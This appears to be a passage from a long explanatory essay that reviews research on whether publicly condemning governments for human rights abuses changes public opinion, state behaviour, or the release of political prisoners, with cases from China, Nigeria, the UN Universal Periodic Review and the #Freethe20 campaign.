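Suppose a fifth of citizens seek out foreign criticism and become 5 points more favourable to reform after reading it. The rest avoid it, but would become 5 points less favourable if they read it. An experiment that shows the criticism to everyone will find that average support for reform falls by 3 points. Outside the experiment, only those who seek it out read it, so average support rises by 1 point. The experiment correctly estimates the effect of universal exposure but not the usual effect of foreign criticism.

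To test for such a difference, Gruffydd-Jones recruited 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021. He first asked which of three articles they would like to read, with headlines about American condemnation of China's COVID-19 response, foreign students receiving the vaccine in Guangzhou, and the declining appeal of monster movies. He then randomly assigned everyone to read either the article about American criticism or the one about monster movies, regardless of their choice.

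In the critical article, adapted from real reports, the US Secretary of State accused China of concealing the outbreak and failing to act against it. Gruffydd-Jones chose a hostile rival and a familiar topic because he thought the combination was especially likely to provoke a backlash.

Nationalists tended to avoid the criticism, although he had predicted that they would be most eager to read it, perhaps because they enjoy arguing with it. Of the 397 people who chose the critical article, 61.5 percent were above average in nationalism, compared with 73.6 percent of those who chose something else.

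Among people who had declined the article, reading it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and with local government by 4.8. It also made them 3.2 points more likely to call China the best country in the world and 5.2 points more likely to call it democratic. Among those who had chosen the article, nearly all the effects were below one point, and none was statistically significant.

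The backlash showed up in general support for the government. Views of how well officials had handled COVID-19 hardly changed in either group, probably because a year of personal experience had settled them. People who had declined the article also became 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into the authorities' early response. Campaigners would normally welcome that, but Gruffydd-Jones suspects that some respondents wanted an inquiry to clear their government. This result is also less secure than the others, because both groups became more supportive of inquiries when he regrouped people by whether they wanted to read the criticism at all.

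Nobody who chose the vaccine story received it, but within that group only those who read the criticism showed a backlash. This counts against an explanation he considered, that people were simply annoyed at receiving an article they had not chosen. Prior familiarity with the criticism is also unlikely to explain why those who chose it reacted differently. In a pilot study two months earlier, 174 of 210 respondents already knew of foreign criticism of China's COVID-19 policies, and nationalists were as likely to know as anyone else.

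The experiment's comparison probably understates the effect of criticism in both groups, because everyone saw the critical headline, even those who then read about films. Participants stated a preference among three articles, which differs from browsing the news, and the sample was younger, more urban and better educated than the population. The experiment found no measurable effect among 397 people, but this does not rule out a small one.

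Still, the difference between the groups is large enough to change how we interpret the earlier studies. About two thirds of participants declined the article. Satisfaction with the central government would rise by roughly 2 points on average if everyone read it, but would barely change if only those who wanted it did. The backlashes in the earlier experiments may be real, but they would occur only when criticism is prominent enough to reach people who would rather avoid it.

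### Why a government might spread criticism of itself

A government that wants a backlash therefore has to take the criticism to the people who avoid it. Chinese state media do this often. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported at least 228 separate instances of foreign human rights pressure between 1979 and 2011, according to Gruffydd-Jones's 2018 paper. In January 2012 it quoted Human Rights Watch's claim that the authorities had relocated 80 percent of Tibet's population. Few Chinese readers would otherwise have heard this claim.

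Chinese state media mainly reported criticism from the United States, especially when relations were tense, and linked it to the rivalry between the two countries. By contrast, the authorities tried to suppress all news of Liu Xiaobo's Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. Gruffydd-Jones concludes that nationalist newspapers print foreign criticism because it helps the government, rather than because readers ask for it. Printing it is risky, since people may learn of failures they had not known about.

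A visible backlash is therefore poor evidence about criticism in general, because the government may have selected the criticism most likely to produce one. Critics also control only part of the publicity their criticism gets. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that campaigners who fear a backlash should avoid publicising their criticism widely in the target country, so that it reaches only the citizens who look for it. This would fall between open condemnation and confidential talks. But those citizens did not change their minds in his experiment, so low-profile criticism would have to apply pressure in some other way, such as through foreign governments.

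### The critic and the wording

The Israeli experiment suggests that critics do better when the audience sees them as insiders, and the Chinese experiment suggests that a neutral outsider does less harm than a rival. The climate experiments do not show this pattern. In January 2021, Tingley and Tomz told 2,878 Americans that the United States had cut emissions by only 5 percent, and varied who objected. Approval fell by 13 to 19 points, with no systematic difference between criticism from allies, other countries or both. In Brazil, it also made no difference whether the critic was an ally or an adversary, or whether critics described the Amazon as belonging to all of humanity, which might have sounded like a threat to Brazil's sovereignty.

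Critics can change their wording more easily than their identity. Human rights organisations worry about appearing racist, and governments exploit this. After Amnesty International called Israel an apartheid state in 2022, Israel's foreign ministry accused the organisation of antisemitism. *6+1 Questions* (Búzás and Bassan-Nygate, 2025) describes two experiments with 6,739 Americans that tested whether careful wording helps. The experiments varied whether the criticism targeted Israel or China, whether the critic denounced racism, and whether the accused government replied with a charge of racism or of misinformation.

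*Race, shaming, and international human rights* (2024), a summary of the results, reports that the criticism made Americans less favourable to both countries without increasing antisemitism or anti-Asian prejudice. Yet almost 60 percent of respondents in the control group agreed that Amnesty's apartheid report was antisemitic. Explicit anti-racist wording made criticism seem less biased. Accusing the critic of racism won back some, but not all, of the support the government had lost.

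These respondents were judging other people's countries, so the result cannot show that Israelis or Chinese would more readily accept carefully worded criticism of their own countries. The Chinese experiment, in which blaming the government rather than the country removed the backlash, is better evidence for that.

### Apology and defiance

A criticised government can also try to change how people react. In two follow-up experiments, Tingley and Tomz added a reply from the US government after the 5 percent cut. Criticism lowered approval by 22 points when the government did not reply, by 8 when it apologised and promised to do more, and by 16 when it told other countries to stop meddling. The defiant reply reduced the loss among Republicans and Independents but increased it among Democrats.

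Apologizing was the better reply even though the government had not cut emissions any further. A government can therefore respond to criticism with words that placate the public instead of making a concession. Tingley and Tomz do not know how long voters would accept an apology if no action followed.

Defiance may be more useful abroad than at home. *Does defiance work?* (*Journal of Peace Research*, 2026) reports experiments on how Americans respond when Japan or China rejects criticism of its human rights record. Defiance increased support for Japan, an American ally, but not for China, a rival. It also weakened support for the local people whose rights were in dispute, and such people often depend on continued foreign pressure. So a government can gain from defiance without improving its own image, if foreigners lose interest in the people it has wronged.

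### What criticism earns the critic

If criticism so often fails or backfires, governments may keep issuing it partly because their own voters like it. Bassan-Nygate (2025), in *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?*, tested this on 1,200 Americans in March 2022. Participants read about a foreign country that violated human rights, and half learned that the US government had condemned it at the United Nations. The violations continued in both versions, so nobody could credit the condemnation with ending them.

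Even so, average approval of how the US government had handled the situation rose from 3 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Belief that the government itself respected human rights rose from 3.7 to 5.4. In a second experiment with 3,000 people, condemnation raised Americans' approval by about 1.4 points, and approval rose even when the target was an ally with security and economic ties to the United States.

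Weak evidence also suggests that condemning others makes people more tolerant of abuses at home. In the first experiment, average opposition to torture in the United States fell from 5.8 to 5.6. Bassan-Nygate attributes this to moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel freer to accept a bad one. The effect was small, and in the second experiment it was statistically significant only after adjusting for other variables.

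Real voters may pay less attention than survey participants. Bassan-Nygate therefore examined more than 70 countries between 2008 and 2020, using the criticisms governments made in the Universal Periodic Review, in which United Nations members comment on each other's human rights records. Where governments criticised more countries, citizens were slightly more likely to vote for the incumbent the following year. The association is weak, and popular governments may differ from others in many ways.

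Foreign audiences may also reward the critic. In *Champions and Pariahs*, Bassan-Nygate found that when one country criticises another over human rights, people in a third country think worse of the target and better of the critic.

These experiments compared condemning a country with not condemning it. They did not compare condemnation with private talks. The political incentive is still fairly clear, because voters cannot reward a government for talks they don't know about. A government may therefore choose censure even when it expects a private approach to achieve more. Such cases lower the success rate of public censure, though the governments issuing it may never have thought a concession likely.

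### From survey answers to policy

A change in public opinion does not necessarily change policy. Tingley and Tomz asked Americans whether they approved of the government's actions, and acknowledge that the effect on politicians' ratings might have been smaller. The Chinese participants answered questions straight after reading an article, so the shifts of 3 to 5 points may have faded within days. Even a lasting shift would have to matter more to leaders than the economic or political disadvantages of doing what the critics want.

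Public opinion can still influence a government that holds no competitive elections. Gruffydd-Jones cites Kinzelbach's view that public anger over wrongful executions drove China's recent restrictions on the death penalty. In the best-known case, the state executed Nie Shubin for a murder to which another man confessed ten years later. Chinese citizens were responding to an injustice at home, so the case does not show that foreigners can direct their opinions.

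If backlash against foreign criticism makes a government more popular, the government may find it easier to refuse a demand, but it won't necessarily do more of what the critics condemned. Most of the Brazilian nationalists who wanted to reject foreign complaints, for example, opposed leaving international climate agreements. The experiments measured support for governments, policies and activists, but did not track whether governments then cut emissions, changed laws or arrested fewer people.

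## Do governments treat people better or worse after being condemned?

To study how governments behave after being condemned, political scientists compare many countries over many years. They score each government's conduct annually, count how often outsiders condemned it, and check whether the score was better or worse a year or more later. These studies cover real censure and real abuses, but their main weakness is that nobody chose at random which governments to condemn.

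### The first global test

*Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) was the first global study of this kind. It examined 145 countries between 1975 and 2000 and counted censure from three sources: press releases and background reports by Amnesty International, articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and critical resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. Each country received a yearly score from 0 to 3 for the number of these sources that had targeted it.

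She measured two kinds of abuse. Political terror, scored from 0 to 8, covers killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Violations of political rights, scored from 0 to 6, include abuse of the electoral process and limits on political participation. Her basic model relates abuse in one year to censure in the previous year, controlling for earlier abuse, wealth, population, war, democracy and treaty commitments.

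Terror did not fall after censure. It rose slightly after heavier publicity from Amnesty. The estimates for the magazines, the UN and the combined index were also positive but not statistically significant. When Hafner-Burton separated the forms of terror, she found statistically significant increases in torture and disappearances after broad censure. The increases were small. Going from no Amnesty publicity to the most in her data would raise the terror score by about 0.1 points the following year.

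The evidence that political rights improve is weaker than the article's summary implies. In the basic model, the estimates are close to zero. Violations were significantly lower three years after censure. In a smaller sample of 40 countries, they were also significantly lower one year after censure in some regions, including the Americas and Asia. But the regional improvements disappear in a model that compares each country only with its own record.

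Hafner-Burton also used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on the variation in censure that outside factors explain. These included the size of a country's armed forces and how often it missed votes in the UN General Assembly. With this method, censure appeared to reduce violations of political rights, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The method works only if the outside factors affect repression solely through censure, and the size of the armed forces probably affects repression in other ways too.

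### Why a government might hold elections and keep torturing

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for why some governments make political reforms while continuing to use terror. Some leaders would like to improve, but can change a law more easily than they can control their police or disarm a militia. Others hold an election to ease foreign pressure, then terrorise the opposition to avoid losing power.

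She finds both improvement and abuse in Nigeria. General Sani Abacha, who seized power in November 1993, faced condemnation from Amnesty, the Western press and the United Nations. In 1995 his government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other campaigners despite American and European pressure. Abacha cared about his image, and issued a video and a book blaming foreign propaganda for damaging it. He also allowed local elections, but his security forces frightened people away from the polls.

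Olusegun Obasanjo, the elected president who took office after Abacha's death and a short military transition, was more interested in reform. He opened investigations into past abuses and dismissed senior military officers. Yet almost 1,000 people died within a few months of the transition, mainly in ethnic and local fighting that his government could not stop. The two leaders' records would look similar in a dataset, with political rights improving and terror continuing, but only Abacha used terror to cancel out his own reforms.

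*International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt 2025) likewise argues that states under scrutiny at the UN Human Rights Council respond strategically, adopting some visible measures to hold abusers to account in order to signal that they intend to comply. On this account, many of these measures would be token concessions.

### How censure can look harmful when it isn't

A government's score for torture depends on what monitors find out. Suppose the police torture 100 people one year and monitors document 20 of the cases. A foreign campaign then brings in more investigators and encourages victims to talk. The next year the police torture 80 people and monitors document 40 of the cases. The recorded number has doubled, while the real number has fallen by a fifth.

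Better reporting could account for part of Hafner-Burton's pattern. Torture and disappearances happen out of sight, so extra attention should raise the recorded number. Elections and laws are visible whether or not anyone campaigns about them, so extra attention should affect political rights scores much less. Terror would therefore appear to rise with no matching decline in political rights, even if no government responded to censure by torturing more people. Hafner-Burton acknowledges that reporting problems could explain her results.

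Selection can have the same effect, because organisations tend to speak up when a situation is getting worse. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *name and shame campaign* (2015) quotes a study of the Bosnian war that compared the timing of violence with that of public statements by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC voiced concern 13 times, 11 of them mildly, and usually only after a massacre. Killing did not decline in the following weeks. A researcher who knew only that the statements and killings came close together might conclude that the statements had made things worse.

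Hafner-Burton controls for the previous year's abuse, which removes some of this bias but not all of it, since campaigners may also know that an election is coming or that the army has just moved into a rebellious province. Condemned governments may have become more violent and still have killed fewer people than they would have without the attention. Hafner-Burton mentions this possibility and credits Fearon with raising it.

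*Human rights "naming & shaming" and civil war violence* found that UN censure seemed to reduce violence in civil wars, but some estimates changed sign or lost significance when the researchers used instrumental variables instead of earlier censure. They concluded that annual data were too coarse. A government that massacres villagers in March, is condemned in April and holds back in May gets one score for the whole year, which hides the change.

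### Mass killing

Censure has a better record in the worst cases. In *J'Accuse!*, Krain (2012) studied genocides and politicides that were under way between 1976 and 2008. A politicide is a mass killing that targets people for their political opposition rather than their ethnic or religious identity. He found that censure by Amnesty, the Northern media and the UN Commission on Human Rights each significantly reduced the severity of the killing. Hafner-Burton found that censure from much the same sources did nothing to reduce terror in general.

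Part of the difference may come from the cases, since a government already killing on a huge scale has more room to kill less, and most such campaigns subside eventually. In a later model by Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman, a typical politicide had a 63 percent chance of becoming less severe without any Amnesty reports and a 66.5 percent chance with one, according to Peace Science Digest. Censure helped only in politicides, not when killers chose victims by identity.

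An increase of 3.5 percentage points is small, but a report costs little compared with sending troops, and even a slight decline in such a campaign could save many people. Broache and Cronin-Furman could not test the mechanisms they proposed, so the reason for the difference between the two types of killing is unclear.

### Local groups and outside allies

Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, found roughly the opposite of the common view that a target becomes more stubborn as more critics join in. They used records of censure by more than 400 human rights organisations, taken from Reuters reports and each listing who did what to whom. One entry is Human Rights Watch's demand for action by the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001. The sample covered about 130 states from 1992 to 2004, or some 1,300 combinations of country and year.

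Censure by these organisations did not improve a government's conduct by itself. Protection from abuses such as torture and killing did improve when many rights groups were also active inside the country, or when other governments, international bodies or outside individuals also criticised the government, and it improved more when both conditions held. Murdie and Davis explain in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* that outside pressure mattered more than local groups, and that improvement was likely under heavy outside pressure even in countries with no rights groups.

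Kinzelbach and Lehmann's 2015 review of the academic literature, *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?*, also concluded that censure works best when domestic and international actors coordinate. They place more weight on domestic opposition and treat foreign criticism as a remedy when a government leaves that opposition little room to act.

When other states join a campaign, the target may be reacting to the prospect of losing trade or aid, so these results do not show that words alone become persuasive once enough people say them. *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions* (Murdie and Peksen, 2013) found that human rights groups' activities make sanctions against repressive governments more likely. In the earlier inequality, the extra critics may have raised p × c, by making a penalty larger or more likely, and not just the cost of exposure.

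The type of government may also matter, but the findings conflict. Hendrix and Wong (2012) used Western press reports and Amnesty's publicity, and found that after censure, treatment improved in autocracies but was unaffected or got worse in democracies and mixed regimes. Hafner-Burton had also found that democracies responded no better, but she did not find that autocracies improved. Perhaps foreign reports add more where the local press cannot publish such information.

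### Friends and rivals

Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that studies of censure have neglected the relationship between critic and target. She told UChicago News that a government loses little by condemning a rival and may even benefit by damaging the rival's reputation. Governments therefore condemn their rivals whether or not they care about the abuse, often in inflammatory language. The target can dismiss the accusation as hostility, and its leaders may gain support at home for standing firm.

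Criticising a friend is riskier. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the United States was reluctant to condemn Saudi Arabia, which threatened economic retaliation. Many of China's partners, including Muslim countries, have refused to condemn its treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. A government that criticises a friend anyway must care enough to risk the relationship, so the friend has reason to believe the criticism is sincere, and something to lose by ignoring it.

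Trager applies the same reasoning to private threats. The difference in risk also creates a selection problem. Terman writes in Public Seminar that censure is most common where it is least likely to work. If most critics are rivals, the average effect of censure could be close to zero even if criticism from friends is quite influential.

Decent evidence supports her account of who criticises whom. *US Human Rights Shaming Data* (2022) describes an analysis of 17,275 State Department press releases from 2001 to 2016. National security interests helped to explain which countries Washington criticised and when, while domestic public opinion seemed to matter less. The weaker role of public opinion seems somewhat at odds with the survey evidence that Americans reward their government for condemning abuses, although presidents may not often seek that reward.

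### The Universal Periodic Review

To test whether governments listen more to criticism from friendly states, Terman and the political scientist Erik Voeten used the Universal Periodic Review, which the UN Human Rights Council has run since 2008. Each UN member takes a turn presenting a report on its own record. Other governments make recommendations, and the government under review then declares publicly which of them it supports. It has about four and a half years to act before its next review.

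The review suits the question because every recommendation is equally public, whoever makes it, which is rare in diplomacy. Terman and Voeten's data covered 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions, each classified by subject and by how demanding it was.

| What the recommendation asks for | Share that governments accepted |
|---|---|
| Little or no change, such as sharing best practices | 96% |
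| General action, such as engaging with an issue | 84% |
| A specific change in behaviour | 56% |

States made less demanding recommendations to their military allies and to states that voted more like them in the General Assembly. At Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate it, and Japan, one of its aid donors, called it a model of democracy. But military allies did sometimes press each other hard, making 1,454 recommendations of the most demanding kind.

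Governments were also more likely to accept recommendations from friendly states. Among recommendations that covered the same broad subject and were about equally demanding, the chance of acceptance was 6 percentage points higher when the critic's voting record was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between countries) closer to the target's. The increase was 8 points for the most demanding recommendations. Governments were also more receptive to states that sold them weapons.

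The results for other ties were less consistent. Military alliances mattered only when Terman and Voeten left voting similarity out of the analysis, and aid mattered in some versions but not others. The aid result is a little surprising, since donors have one of the clearest forms of leverage. Governments also listened more to states with better human rights records than their own, so the critic's credibility matters somewhat even without a strategic tie.

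The comparison is good but not perfect. Terman and Voeten sorted recommendations into eight subjects and three levels of demand, but two recommendations with the same subject and level can still differ greatly. A friend might ask a government to sign a convention against torture, while a rival asks it to prosecute the head of the security service. The government could accept the first and reject the second for reasons unrelated to friendship. Friends may also choose recommendations they already know the government will accept.

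Accepting a recommendation is also much easier than carrying it out. UPR Info, the non-profit that collected the data, calculated that states had at least partly implemented 48 percent of accepted recommendations two and a half years after a review, compared with 19 percent of the others. Governments presumably accept what they already intend to do, so acceptance may have caused little of this gap. Even if it caused all 29 percentage points, raising acceptance by 6 points would raise implementation by less than 2 points.

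Terman and Voeten provide good evidence that governments listen more to friendly states, but only weak evidence that friendly states change what happens in prisons and police stations. Governments listened to friends even in public, so close ties, rather than privacy, may explain part of quiet diplomacy's apparent success.

### Criticism with praise

Whether criticism comes with praise may matter too. *For better or worse* (Kahn-Nisser, 2021) studied reports by UN treaty bodies, the committees that monitor whether states keep their human rights treaties. Some reports mainly criticised a government, some mainly praised its progress, and others did both. Human rights protection was worse after criticism without praise or praise without criticism. It was better after reports that combined them, and improved with the amount of both in the report.

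Kahn-Nisser suggests that a mixed report helps officials work out how to meet their obligations by telling them what they have done right and what remains. That would make the reports a form of instruction as well as pressure. Governments did not do well after praise alone, as they should have if committees were simply praising those already reforming. It is still possible that governments which cooperate closely with a committee receive longer and more balanced reports, and would have improved anyway.

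### What a tally of the studies can tell us

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* reviews 23 reports on whether censure helps to prevent mass atrocities. Only two deal with mass atrocities directly, and the other 21 cover related outcomes such as civilian deaths, human rights violations and the return of civil war. The findings are mixed, with little evidence about what makes censure more effective.

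The review's US Holocaust Memorial Museum source list includes most of the studies described above, so the review does not independently confirm that the effects are mixed. The studies differ in who issued the censure, which abuses they measured and which governments they covered, so several could be right about different situations, and their mixed findings do not mean that the true effect is zero.

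An earlier edition, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Effect of Naming And Shaming on Mass Atrocities and Closely-Related Outcomes*, covered 19 reports and found moderate evidence that one factor makes censure more effective, which is having an international organisation issue it. It also describes two cases that show how little a single outcome can prove.

In September 2009, security forces in Guinea fired on protesters in a stadium, killing more than 150 people. The United States, France and the UN Secretary-General condemned the military government, and the European Union and African organisations imposed sanctions. In December an assassination attempt injured the country's leader, Moussa Dadis Camara. He went abroad to recover, and Guinea held elections in 2010. In Sudan, American officials called the killing in Darfur genocide in 2004 and repeatedly condemned President Omar al-Bashir,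 who also faced sanctions and an international criminal investigation. He stayed in power until 2019. The different outcomes are weak evidence about the effect of condemnation, because both countries also faced sanctions, and the assassination attempt had more to do with Camara's departure than any foreign statement did.

### The abuses that never happen

Most of these studies look at what governments do after outsiders condemn them. Kaire (2024), in *Get the word out*, argues that this leaves out the governments that censure influences most. A government that avoids torture because it fears exposure is never condemned for torture, so in the data it looks the same as one that never considered torture.

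Suppose 100 governments are tempted to torture their opponents. The prospect of exposure deters 30 of them. The other 70 go ahead, outsiders condemn them all, and two stop. A researcher who studies only the condemned governments will find a success rate below 3 percent, even though the practice of exposing torture has prevented or ended it in 32 countries.

The same reasoning explains why condemnation might achieve so little when it arrives. A government that expects exposure to harm it takes this into account before it commits an abuse. If it goes ahead anyway, it has already decided that the abuse is worth the criticism, so only censure more damaging than it expected should change its mind.

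Deterrence is hard to observe directly, so Kaire measured human rights monitoring instead, using worldwide data from 1976 to 2017. His measure combined how much information is available about each country with how many organisations and journalists produce it. A heavily monitored government knows that its abuses are likely to be exposed. He reports in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* that actual censure had no effect, but monitoring lowered the chance of new abuses by 30 percent in many countries, and about 85 percent of countries saw statistically significant improvements as monitoring increased.

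Torture that leaves scars and "stealth" torture, which is meant to go undetected, were also both about 60 percent less common in countries near the top of the monitoring range than in those near the bottom. If monitoring merely drove torturers to hide their methods, stealth torture should have increased. It may have increased unnoticed, but better monitoring ought to uncover more of it. This makes the finding more convincing than a similar decline in a study where recorded abuse would normally rise with attention.

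The causal direction is harder to establish. Monitors work most easily in countries where the government lets them in, and a government that plans to torture people has good reason to keep them out. Some of the association may therefore exist because governments that admit monitors were less abusive to begin with.

Kaire's example is the Zapatista rebellion in Mexico in 1994, when a small guerrilla group took up arms to demand political inclusion for indigenous people. The army soon surrounded the rebels, and the government had a long history of crushing dissent, but it negotiated. Kaire attributes this to the journalists and campaigners who were watching from around the world. This is plausible, though nobody can observe what the government would have done if they hadn't been watching.

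Kaire does not recommend replacing censure with monitoring, because governments would stop fearing exposure if it never led to criticism. He argues that condemning one government can also discourage others from following its example. His results do not test that argument directly, since they relate monitoring in each country to abuse there. If he is right, a condemnation that does nothing for current victims could still protect people elsewhere, but it would look like a failure in a study that follows only the condemned government.

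## Does publicity help or harm political prisoners?

Campaigns for individual prisoners provide clearer evidence of publicity's effects than national torture scores do. A torture score combines the conduct of thousands of police officers and guards, and it can rise simply because monitors looked harder. The release of a named prisoner has a date, and researchers can compare that person with others held by the same government at the same time whom nobody abroad had mentioned. But the evidence is also narrower, since a government can free one critic and go on arresting others.

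### Before and after sentencing in China

Gruffydd-Jones took his cases from the political prisoner database of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. The commission compiles the database from public sources, such as Chinese newswires and human rights groups, and by April 2017 the database covered almost 8,800 people. He counted a prisoner as publicised if their name had appeared in the *New York Times*, an Amnesty urgent action or the State Department's annual human rights report before their release.

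He studied releases before sentencing using 1,874 detentions since 2008 that each lasted more than fifteen days. About 7 percent of these detainees received publicity, and 11 percent were released before sentencing. He studied early release from a sentence using 789 prisoners who had left custody since 1994, and 29 percent of them had been released early.

Both samples exclude people whose fate is unknown. The database records, for example, that a court sentenced Mao Yongfang, a Falun Gong follower, to six years in 2009, but not whether she left prison. Observers are more likely to hear about the release of a well-known prisoner. If Gruffydd-Jones had assumed that these people were still in prison, publicity could have looked more effective than it was.

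Publicised detainees were about 70 percent more likely to be released before sentencing than unpublicised ones, after adjustment for the type of case and the prisoner's sex, province and dates of detention. Publicity had no measurable effect once a court had sentenced the prisoner.

The 70 percent increase is less dramatic in absolute terms because release was rare. If 11 of every 100 detainees would go free without publicity, a 70 percent increase brings that to about 19, which means 8 more people freed and 81 still sentenced. This is only an illustration, since the activists who attract the most attention have better chances than the average detainee even without publicity, but it is close to his estimate of 7.4 percentage points. When he matched publicised detainees with similar unpublicised ones, the estimates rose to roughly 11 to 17 points.

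For sentenced prisoners, his estimate is too imprecise to show that publicity had no effect. On average, 29 percent of them got out early, and the estimate is compatible with publicity lowering that figure by about 10 percentage points or raising it by about 8.

His other tests support the finding that attention helped before sentencing. Detainees whom Amnesty publicised were more likely to go free, but those profiled by Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a small organisation he used as a placebo, were not. Releases before sentencing also rose by over 50 percent in the weeks around high-level meetings between the United States and China. Early releases of sentenced prisoners did not rise significantly, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect differed before and after sentencing.

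### Low-value and high-value concessions

Gruffydd-Jones attributes the contrast to how much the government wants to keep each person in detention. Local officials in China win promotion partly by keeping their districts quiet, so they may detain people whom Beijing has little reason to hold. The central government loses almost nothing by releasing these low-value detainees, and even mild embarrassment abroad can be enough to make it do so. It considers high-value detainees dangerous and will put up with a lot of criticism to keep them.

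By the time of a trial, the government has released many low-value detainees and has usually decided that holding the others is worth the criticism. Appeals for release after sentencing are therefore mostly for the prisoners it is least willing to give up.

He illustrates this with two Tibetan writers. Police arrested Tagyal in 2010 after he wrote an open letter criticising the official response to an earthquake. Foreign newspapers and Amnesty took up his case, and he was released on bail three months later. Amnesty also campaigned immediately for Shokjang, whom police detained in March 2015 over an essay protesting against the presence of security forces in Tibet, but he was sentenced to three years and served the full term. His criticism was aimed at the central government's policy towards Tibet as a whole rather than, like Tagyal's, at the handling of one local disaster.

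The explanation is somewhat circular because nobody measured either man's value to the government in advance, and we judge Tagyal to be low-value partly because he got out. A better test would rank detainees before anyone knew the outcome, perhaps by the seriousness of the charge or the level of government that ordered the arrest.

The distinction applies to more than prisoners. A concession is low-value if the target can make it without giving up anything it thinks it needs, however much the concession matters to the person who benefits. In the earlier inequality, v is then small, so modest harm to the target from exposure can be enough to win the concession. For a high-value concession, the sender normally has to add a substantial inducement.

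### Longer sentences for those who stay

Among detainees who went to trial, those with publicity beforehand received sentences over 1.5 years longer. Gruffydd-Jones thinks this is consistent with his account. If publicity frees low-value detainees, the publicised detainees who remain will be high-value and would have received long sentences anyway.

A competing explanation is backlash, in which courts punish people more harshly because foreigners have taken up their cases. Jerome Cohen, a scholar of Chinese law whom Gruffydd-Jones cites, argues that something like this happened to Akmal Shaikh, a British man whom China sentenced to death for smuggling heroin. After British protests turned the case into a test of China's resistance to foreign pressure, the court did not order the psychiatric assessment that would have been normal and might have saved him.

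Removing low-value detainees from the average is unlikely to explain the whole difference in sentence length. Suppose that, without publicity, 89 of 100 detainees would receive prison sentences averaging five years. Publicity frees 8 of them, who would each have received two years. The average for the remaining 81 rises by less than four months, to 5.3 years. Even if publicity freed 17 people, the average would rise by only eight or nine months, about half the reported difference.

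The rest could come from backlash or from the choice of cases. Campaigners may publicise people who already face serious charges, and his comparison of sentences does not adjust for the charge. Which explanation is right matters a great deal to a detainee's family. In the example with 8 releases, publicity prevents 16 years of imprisonment. If it also added more than two and a half months to each of the other 81 sentences, it would cause more imprisonment than it prevented. Release before trial has other benefits, and publicity may protect prisoners from mistreatment, but the study does not show whether publicity reduces the total time people spend in prison.

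### Why American attention stopped helping

From 2008 onwards, publicity seems to have made early release from a sentence less likely. The change is concentrated among prisoners whom only the State Department had named, who were more likely than others to be released early in the years before 2008 and less likely from then on. Attention from only Amnesty or the *New York Times* made little difference in either period.

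Gruffydd-Jones suggests that as China grew richer, it had less to fear from American sanctions, and that refusing American demands became a way to show its strength to Washington. He found less support for the popular idea that Chinese leaders refuse in order to look tough at home, since prisoners whose cases appeared in the Chinese press were no less likely to be released early. But the *People's Daily* had reported on only about 5 percent of sentenced prisoners, so this test could easily have missed a modest effect. Records also improved over time, which makes earlier and later prisoners hard to compare.

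Changes in private pressure over the same years may explain part of the pattern. John Kamm founded the Dui Hua Foundation, which submits lists of prisoners to Chinese officials and asks about their cases. He followed 75 political prisoners whose names an American official, Lorne Craner, had handed to China's foreign ministry in 2001. Over the next five years, more than half were released or had their sentences reduced, three times the rate of early release among other known political prisoners serving sentences at the time.

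This is not a controlled study, so Craner's staff may have picked prisoners with better prospects, and Kamm has spent decades promoting such lists. Still, the difference is large, and it concerns sentenced prisoners, whom publicity did not measurably help. If the State Department privately raised the cases of the same people it named in public, its reports may have received credit for what the lists achieved.

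The lists later lost much of their force. In *As China prepares to resume bilateral human rights dialogues*, Kamm cites a senior Chinese official who said China saw no further need for human rights concessions once it had joined the World Trade Organization and other countries had lifted their post-1989 sanctions. Kamm knows of no written reply to a government's list since 2012. At one meeting, the head of the Chinese delegation played video games on his phone while a list lay on the table. In 2013 the Chinese side accepted an American list only after intense pressure, and said it would be the last.

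So the decline that Gruffydd-Jones found may partly reflect a decline in private bargaining and the leverage behind it. The European Union's experience also suggests that leverage matters more than privacy. Ahead of the EU's fortieth human rights dialogue with China, Human Rights Watch (2025) complained that raising individual cases behind closed doors had produced no concrete improvements. Kinzelbach partly attributes the dialogue's limited impact to the EU's unwillingness to use coercive measures, according to a Council on Foreign Relations summary of an interview with her. But the EU had some success in individual cases when it worked with the United States.

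### The #Freethe20 campaign

China is hard to pressure, and Gruffydd-Jones expects that weaker states may respond better to publicity. Myrick and Weinstein studied #Freethe20, a US campaign aimed at a wider range of governments. It launched in September 2015, around the twentieth anniversary of the UN women's conference in Beijing. American officials had considered focusing on Chinese activists but decided to feature twenty women from thirteen countries. One of them, in North Korea, was not named, so the public could follow only 19 cases.

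| Group | Women | Free within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Featured in the campaign | 19 | 17 (89%) |
| Considered but not featured | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| Considered, not featured, and still held at the launch | 14 | 4 (29%) |

The bottom row comes from the list of names in their appendix. Seven of the eleven unfeatured women who went free did so before the campaign began, so the gap is wider among women who were still in custody when it began. Quiet diplomacy may have helped free some of those seven, since the State Department was already following all the cases.

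Myrick and Weinstein also compared the featured women with 233 women in the same countries whom Amnesty had publicised in urgent actions between 2000 and 2015. About 44 percent of these women had been freed, half the rate for the featured women. The difference was about 54 percentage points after Myrick and Weinstein adjusted for country and features of each case. Among women in prison in 2015, it was about 82 points.

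Amnesty had already publicised every woman in this comparison group. The featured women still did better, so publicity alone probably does not explain their success.

### Were the featured women easier to free?

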